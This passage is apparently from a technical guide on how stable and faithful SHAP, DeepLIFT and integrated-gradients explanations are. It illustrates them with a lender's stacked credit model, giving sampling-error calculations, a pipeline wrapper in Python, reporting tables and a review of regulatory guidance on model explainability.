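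KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP both give approximations for the neural network, so their disagreement doesn't show which one was wrong. KernelSHAP had a particularly hard task, since its default budget for 2,048 features is 6,144 coalitions, and there are 4,096 coalitions that contain just one feature or lack just one. Its attributions for the network had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.76 with its attributions for the two SVMs, but only a low correlation with DeepSHAP's for the same network. The models may have learned similar patterns, or KernelSHAP's approximation may have made its explanations look alike.

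Lamens and Bajorath also removed the least important features step by step and retrained the models. Accuracy fell at about the same rate whichever method had ranked the features, and much more slowly than when they removed features at random. Around 50 features were enough for a moderately accurate model. All the methods found useful features, so the choice matters little for selecting features. It matters more to a chemist who wants to know which part of a particular molecule determined the prediction.

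One recommendation is to run a model-agnostic and a model-specific method together. This is a sensible way to find problems, but resolving a disagreement still requires comparing both methods with exact values, on a small network or on grouped features. Even when the methods agree, they may share an error.

### What gradient-based methods gain and assume

The main advantage of gradient-based methods is speed. For a network with 20 features and 100 background rows, KernelSHAP by default makes 208,800 predictions for one explanation. DeepLIFT needs one forward and one backward pass for each reference input, so DeepSHAP needs about 100 of each for the same background. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per baseline.

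Repeatability is the other advantage. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients use no random sampling, so with a fixed network and baseline, a rerun gives the same attributions apart from rounding. DeepSHAP is repeatable if the background rows stay the same. SmoothGrad uses random noise, but *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) finds that its attributions stabilize with fewer samples than those of C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features that estimates the same quantity.

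However, these methods need access to the network's internal calculations. They cannot explain a stack as a single function if it contains decision trees, and DeepLIFT also needs a suitable rule for every nonlinear layer. A plain gradient can also be zero for a feature that determines the output. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is Gradient × Input. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the correct total of 1 because they compare the input with a baseline of 0.

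The choice of baseline can hide a feature's effect, as the choice of background data can in SHAP. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, note that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give a score of 0 to any input that equals 0, which is true when the baseline is all zeros. Suppose a lender's network rejects an applicant for having no guarantor, and the "guarantor" column is 0 for such applicants. The missing guarantor then gets a score of 0, even though it caused the rejection. An average income also gets a score of 0 if the lender has standardised income, because the average becomes 0. DeepSHAP can avoid this if the background includes people with guarantors and with different incomes.

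Gradient-based explanations can also change abruptly. The first section's network, which computes the smaller of two inputs, outputs 2 at both (2.1, 2) and (2, 2.1). The baseline is (0, 0).

| Method | At (2.1, 2) | At (2, 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Gradient | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

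A tiny change in the input reverses the feature ranking from all three gradient-based methods, while the exact Shapley values stay the same. DeepLIFT's lead on the five data sets above is therefore not a general rule.

Real data also contain many such cases. Vascotto and colleagues (2024) combined the rankings from DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and layerwise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Using the same kind of robustness score with a threshold of 80%, they found that 29.5% of cases in the Adult data and 66% in the wine data fell below the threshold. In a mushroom data set, 98.8% did, although the network classified every training example correctly. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and they note that some data sets need a lower one. But a user who switches to network-specific methods is still likely to get unstable explanations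 for a substantial minority of cases.

### Why stability alone cannot decide

An explanation can be perfectly stable and contain no information about the prediction. Suppose a program ignores both the network and the applicant and gives everyone the same explanation: income 4, debt 3, age 2, savings 1. Its rank correlation between neighbouring cases is always 1, so it would score 100% on the test that DeepLIFT passed with 85.03% on the Adult data. Its average change is 0, so it would also beat LIME on the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues.

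A less obvious version gives every applicant the network's global ranking of features. This is also constant, and it would be roughly right for many applicants. But it would give the same main reason to an applicant with a low income and no debts as to one with a high income and large debts.

Some changes in an explanation are correct because the network's behaviour has changed. In the example where the network outputs the smaller of two inputs, only raising the second input increases the output at (2.1, 2), and only raising the first does so at (2, 2.1). The gradient shows this accurately, while the stable Shapley values suggest that raising either input would help. The unstable gradient is therefore more useful to someone who wants to know what to change, although the Shapley values better explain why the output is 2 rather than 0, since both inputs were needed to produce it.

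Explanations can also be uninformative because of the model rather than the explainer. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* describes models with near-perfect accuracy whose attributions suggested that hardly any feature mattered. The fidelity scores were then too flat to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The paper advises checking for severe overfitting before comparing explainers.

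The same paper suggests that stability may matter more than faithfulness when the audience is non-technical staff, and that faithfulness should come first for regulators. The advice about regulators is sound, but the advice about non-technical staff is questionable because they are less able to notice when a consistent explanation is wrong. A loan officer who passes on a wrong explanation may lead an applicant to fix something that had no effect on the decision.

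## What should a practitioner check, change and report?

A practitioner should first check that the explainer is applied to the right function, then measure how much its attributions vary, and report that variation alongside them. For example, suppose a lender uses a stacked model in which boosted trees and a neural network each estimate the probability of default from the same 20 applicant features, and a logistic regression combines the two estimates. The lender rejects anyone whose combined estimate is above 20% and has to explain one of these rejections.

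The early steps take minutes, and a mistake in them makes the later, slower ones worthless, so the order matters:

1. State the question and the output scale.
2. Wrap the pipeline as one deterministic function of the raw inputs.
3. Test that function on a few rows.
4. Choose the background data and save it.
5. Estimate the cost.
6. Run a small case with a known answer.
7. Repeat the explanation with new seeds.
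8. Raise the budget if the answers vary too much.
9. Retrain the stack if the claim is about the data and not only about this model.

### The question and the output scale

When an American lender denies credit, its stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If an automatic rule rejected the applicant, for example because of a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that factor. It is therefore worth confirming that the stack made the decision before explaining the stack.

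The commentary also describes two ways of choosing reasons from a credit score. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. For a scorecard that adds up points $s_i(x_i)$, the Shapley value with background rows $B$ is

$$\phi_i = s_i(x_i) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} s_i(b_i).$$

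This is the same calculation. If the applicant gets 20 points for income and applicants who just passed average 35, income has an attribution of −15.

The features in the stack interact, so income has no separate points and the match is no longer exact. The commentary accepts other methods with "substantially similar" results but doesn't explain how to judge similarity for such a model. Applicants who only just passed are still a sensible comparison group. The lender then asks why the stack gave this applicant higher log-odds of default than the applicants it scored between 15% and 20%.

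The two ways to get attributions in log-odds can give different answers. If the prediction function returns log-odds, the explainer averages log-odds over the background rows. If the function returns probabilities and the user sets `link="logit"`, the explainer averages the probabilities and then converts the average to log-odds. For two background rows with probabilities of 1% and 19%, the baseline is −3.02 by the first method and −2.20 by the second. The example below uses the first method.

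### Wrapping and testing the pipeline

The function should start from the raw application and include every later step:

```python
network.eval()                               # turn off dropout

def default_log_odds(rows):
    raw = pd.DataFrame(rows, columns=COLUMNS).astype(TYPES)
    x = preprocess.transform(raw)            # fill gaps, add ratios, encode
    p_trees = trees.predict_proba(x)[:, 1]
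    with torch.no_grad():
        z = network(torch.tensor(x, dtype=torch.float32))
    p_net = torch.sigmoid(z).numpy().ravel()
    return meta.decision_function(np.column_stack([p_trees, p_net]))
```

Seldon's one-line example of the same approach passes the preprocessed rows to `clf.predict` and sets `link='logit'`. With a scikit-learn classifier, that line needs `predict_proba` instead, because `predict` returns a label of 0 or 1, and the log-odds of either are infinite.

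The most useful test is to score about 20 past applicants and compare the results with the scores the lender recorded at the time. A mismatch may mean that the function uses a newer model file or fills in missing values differently. The lender should also score a few rows that combine one applicant's income with another's debts and employment, because the explainer will mostly send rows like these. Otherwise, one of them could crash the preprocessing several hours into a run.

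### Background, cost and a known answer

The lender should save the background rows themselves, because a rule such as "100 random applicants scored between 15% and 20%" won't reproduce them once the database has changed. The rows are real people's financial records, so they need the same protection as the rest of the customer data. Seldon recommends trying several ways of choosing the background before using the explanations in practice.

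With 100 background rows, one KernelSHAP run at the default budget takes 208,800 predictions, or about 10 seconds if the function scores 20,000 rows per second. Five runs for each of 500 rejected applicants would take a little over seven hours. They could run overnight, since the commentary allows 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, but they would be far too slow for a website that shows reasons immediately.

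Two small tests have known answers. In the first, the lender replaces the stack with a simple formula, such as twice the debt ratio, and leaves everything else unchanged. If the applicant's debt ratio is 0.45 and the background average is 0.30, the attribution must be 0.30 for the debt ratio and 0 for every other feature. A different result suggests swapped columns, a wrong sign or the wrong background file. This test cannot detect sampling error, because KernelSHAP is exact for additive models.

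The second test uses the real stack but lets only ten features vary, by setting the other ten to the applicant's own values in every background row. KernelSHAP then evaluates all 1,022 coalitions other than the empty and full ones and returns exact values. Running it again with a budget of 200 shows how far a partial sample can be from the exact values for this stack. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one is only mildly reassuring because the sample covers a much smaller share of the coalitions in the full problem.

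### How many samples are enough?

Rerunning the explanation with new seeds gives an estimate of each attribution's standard deviation. Five runs give a poor estimate because, if the errors are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 20 runs, the range is 0.8 to 1.5. It makes sense to do 20 runs per applicant for a pilot group of perhaps 30, which would take under two hours here, and fewer for routine cases.

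SHAP's parameter descriptions for KernelExplainer include `seed`, but the constructor's signature doesn't. A reasonable precaution is to set NumPy's global seed before each run and check that two runs with the same seed agree exactly. If they don't, something else in the pipeline is random.

Suppose that the debt ratio has an attribution of 0.25 and income has 0.21, each with a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the gap of 0.04 has a standard error of

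$$\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.03^2} = 0.042.$$

The gap is smaller than its own standard error, so the order of the two features is unknown. Variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, so reducing the standard error to 0.02 requires

$$\frac{0.03^2 + 0.03^2}{0.02^2} = 4.5$$

times as many samples.

Even that may not settle the order. If the true gap is 0.04 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.02, a test at the 5% level has about an even chance of detecting the gap. To raise that chance to 80%, the lender needs about nine times the original number of samples.

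The two errors are often correlated, because the attributions in each run must add up to the same total. If their correlation is −0.5, the standard error of the gap is 0.052 and the lender needs almost seven times as many samples to reach 0.02. A simpler method is to calculate the gap between the two features' attributions in every run and take the standard deviation of those gaps, which accounts for any correlation.

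Sampling more coalitions helps only if coalition sampling causes the variation between runs. For example, an attribution might have a standard deviation of 0.015 across runs with the same background rows, and 0.03 when the rows change too. Quadrupling either the coalitions or the background rows would take four times as many predictions, but quadrupling the coalitions would reduce the 0.03 only to about 0.027, while quadrupling the rows would reduce it to about 0.020.

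If both sources of variation matter, averaging complete runs takes fewer predictions than enlarging a single run. Multiplying both the coalitions and the background rows by 4.5 takes about 20 times as many predictions. Averaging five runs, each with new coalitions and 100 new background rows, takes only five times as many and reduces the standard error of the gap from 0.042 to 0.019. Runs from the stability test count towards the average, so the lender may already have the runs it needs.

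Some hosted tools limit the number of samples used for each explanation. Google Cloud's *Improve explanations for AutoML image classification* advises users to reduce the approximation error by increasing the number of steps or paths, but the reference page for its sampled Shapley method lists a maximum of 50 feature orderings. Averaging the attributions from several requests gets around this limit if each request draws new orderings.

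If the extra samples take too much computation, the lender should report a tie. In a rejection notice the tie often makes no difference, because both features will be listed as reasons anyway. It matters when it is between the last reason listed and the first one left out. The CFPB's commentary doesn't set a fixed number of reasons. It describes more than four as unlikely to help the applicant, but it also forbids leaving out a principal reason, so naming both tied features is safer.

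### What each check supports

| Claim | Example | Checks it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for one decision | "Debt ratio was a main reason why this stack rejected this applicant." | matching scores, saved background, known-answer tests, reruns for this applicant |
| Ranking for one model | "This stack relies more on debt ratio than on income." | the same, for a representative sample of applicants |
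| Pattern in the data | "Debt ratio is more useful than income for predicting default." | the same, plus good accuracy on held-out data and retrained stacks |

Noise also affects rankings for a whole model, because positive and negative errors don't cancel out in an average of absolute attributions. A feature that the stack never uses has a true attribution of 0 for every applicant. But if each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the feature's average absolute attribution is about 0.024, however many applicants the lender includes. Averaging five runs for each applicant before taking absolute values reduces this to about 0.011.

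To support a claim about the data, the lender should retrain both base learners and the logistic regression with new seeds and resampled training rows, while keeping the explained applicants, background and settings fixed. It should then report how often the two features keep the same order. If ten retrained stacks all agree, the true rate of reversals could still be as high as 26%, and with 30 the upper limit is about 10%. If the order reverses, averaging over models can describe what the training procedure usually learns, but not necessarily what the deployed stack learned.

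These checks don't show that lower debts would make an applicant less likely to default, and they don't directly show what would have changed the decision. To test whether lower debts would have changed it, the lender can lower the debts in the application and run the stack again.

### When to use something else

Grouping is the best option when some features belong together, such as several counts of late payments. With 11 groups instead of 20 features, coalition sampling no longer causes any variation, and explaining all 500 applicants once takes about an hour and a half. The choice of background rows still affects the scores, and the lender loses the separate scores for features within each group.

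If the lender can change the stack, it can get attributions with less computation. If the logistic regression receives the base learners' log-odds instead of their probabilities, the lender can combine their attributions using the regression's weights. TreeSHAP computes the trees' share exactly, so only the network's share needs sampling. If the network has a weight of 0.3, its sampling error also shrinks to 0.3 times its original size. The lender would have to retrain the logistic regression and check that the stack is still as accurate.

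A counterfactual, a change to the application that would have led to approval, may be more useful to applicants who want to know what to do differently. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, suggest that counterfactuals may suit laypeople better than technical explanations. Their example is a mortgage that the bank would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. The lender can check this with a single prediction, which has no sampling error. But many counterfactuals are usually possible, and the applicant may be unable to achieve the one the lender chooses.

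A simpler model is the right choice when the main reasons keep changing even at the largest budget available to the lender and the stack is hardly more accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report similar advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which suggests that insurers consider simpler models if the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would also let financial firms use a complex model that falls slightly short of explainability standards if it performs significantly better and has extra safeguards. To rely on this exception, a lender needs to measure the difference in accuracy on held-out data.

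If the wrapped function doesn't reproduce the recorded scores, or a known-answer test fails, the data science team should not share the attributions with anyone else. In an internal study, the lender can leave them out and say why. It can't do that for a rejected applicant, because the American rules entitle the applicant to specific reasons. It could have a member of staff assess the application afresh and make the decision, but the reasons must then come from what that person reviewed. Asking staff to think of plausible reasons for the stack's decision would not meet the requirement for accuracy.

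### What to report

Another person should be able to rerun the explanation from the report and the saved files. The table shows what a report on the example might contain.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | why this applicant scored higher than applicants between 15% and 20% |
| Model | checksums of the preprocessing, trees, network and logistic regression files |
| Software | SHAP 0.54.1, with the versions of Python, NumPy, PyTorch, scikit-learn and the tree library |
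| Output | log-odds of default, averaged as log-odds |
| Input | the applicant's 20 raw features; no groups |
| Background | five saved files of 100 rows each, with the selection rule and date |
| Absent features | replaced independently of the known ones |
| Budget | 2,088 coalitions per run; `l1_reg="num_features(20)"` |
| Seeds | one for each run, listed with its background file |
| Runs | six started, one ran out of memory, five averaged |
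| Result | debt ratio 0.25, income 0.21; gap 0.04 with a standard error of 0.019 |
| Retraining | none, so no claim about the data |

With only five runs, the standard error is uncertain, and the usual 95% interval for the gap is ±0.053. The report should therefore describe the two features as tied, even though the gap is about twice its standard error.

Practitioners should report failed runs because the failures may not be random. If a lender's explainer tends to run out of time or memory on applicants with long credit histories, a summary of the successful runs will mainly describe applicants with short ones. The lender should report how many applicants it got no explanation for and whether they differ from the rest.

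The software can record some of this automatically. The example record in Seldon's documentation includes the feature groups, background weights, output scale, baseline and explained rows, but not the background rows, number of coalitions, seed or library version.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance generally calls for firms to explain and document their models, but contains much less on whether an explanation would be the same on a second run. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. It recommends adequate documentation but doesn't list what this should contain or discuss the stability of explanations. The guidance is mainly for banks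 with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards.

As part of the same change, the regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the model risk booklet of the Comptroller's Handbook, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the booklet as requiring banks to decide whether a model's explainability is appropriate for its use. Earlier, in May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) on credit decisions based on complex algorithms.

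However, the new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. KernelSHAP arguably fits this definition, because it uses a regression to estimate attributions. A bank could therefore treat KernelSHAP as a model and test it for errors and limitations before using it. The regulators don't suggest this, but it would bring most of the checks above into a process that banks already have.

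The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) advises EU institutions that use AI to document the type of model, the source of the training data, accuracy across groups, possible biases and the system's limitations. It also advises them to consider techniques such as LIME or SHAP. Its list of measures against unexplainable systems does not include testing whether those techniques give consistent results.

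Pérez-Cruz and colleagues come closer, because they list instability among the limitations of explainers. But they define it as large changes in an explanation after small changes in the input, not as variation between identical runs. They also recommend "stability/repeatability testing", but of the model's outputs, not its explanations. The stack in the example would pass such a test because it gives the same applicant the same score every time, yet the order of debt ratio and income in its explanations could still change from run to run. Their proposal to require several explanation methods would not measure this variation either, because different methods can disagree even when each is repeatable.

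Two other documents could accommodate such tests. The international standards body ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. The draft it circulated earlier that year has a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. The draft's annex on limitations has headings for human biases, persuasion, security and communication, but none for variation between runs.

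Singapore's central bank issued AI risk-management guidelines for all financial institutions in October 2026 (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). The requirements for controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert. Fintech News Singapore reported that the proposed version of these controls covered explainability, evaluation and testing. A bank preparing for them could reasonably include its explainers in the tests.

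SHAP's and Seldon's documentation both link the number of samples to the variance of the attributions. This is more specific than the regulators' guidance, but neither gives a threshold for acceptable variation, so the lender has to set its own. A practical starting point is the gap in attribution between the last reason in the notice and the first one left out.
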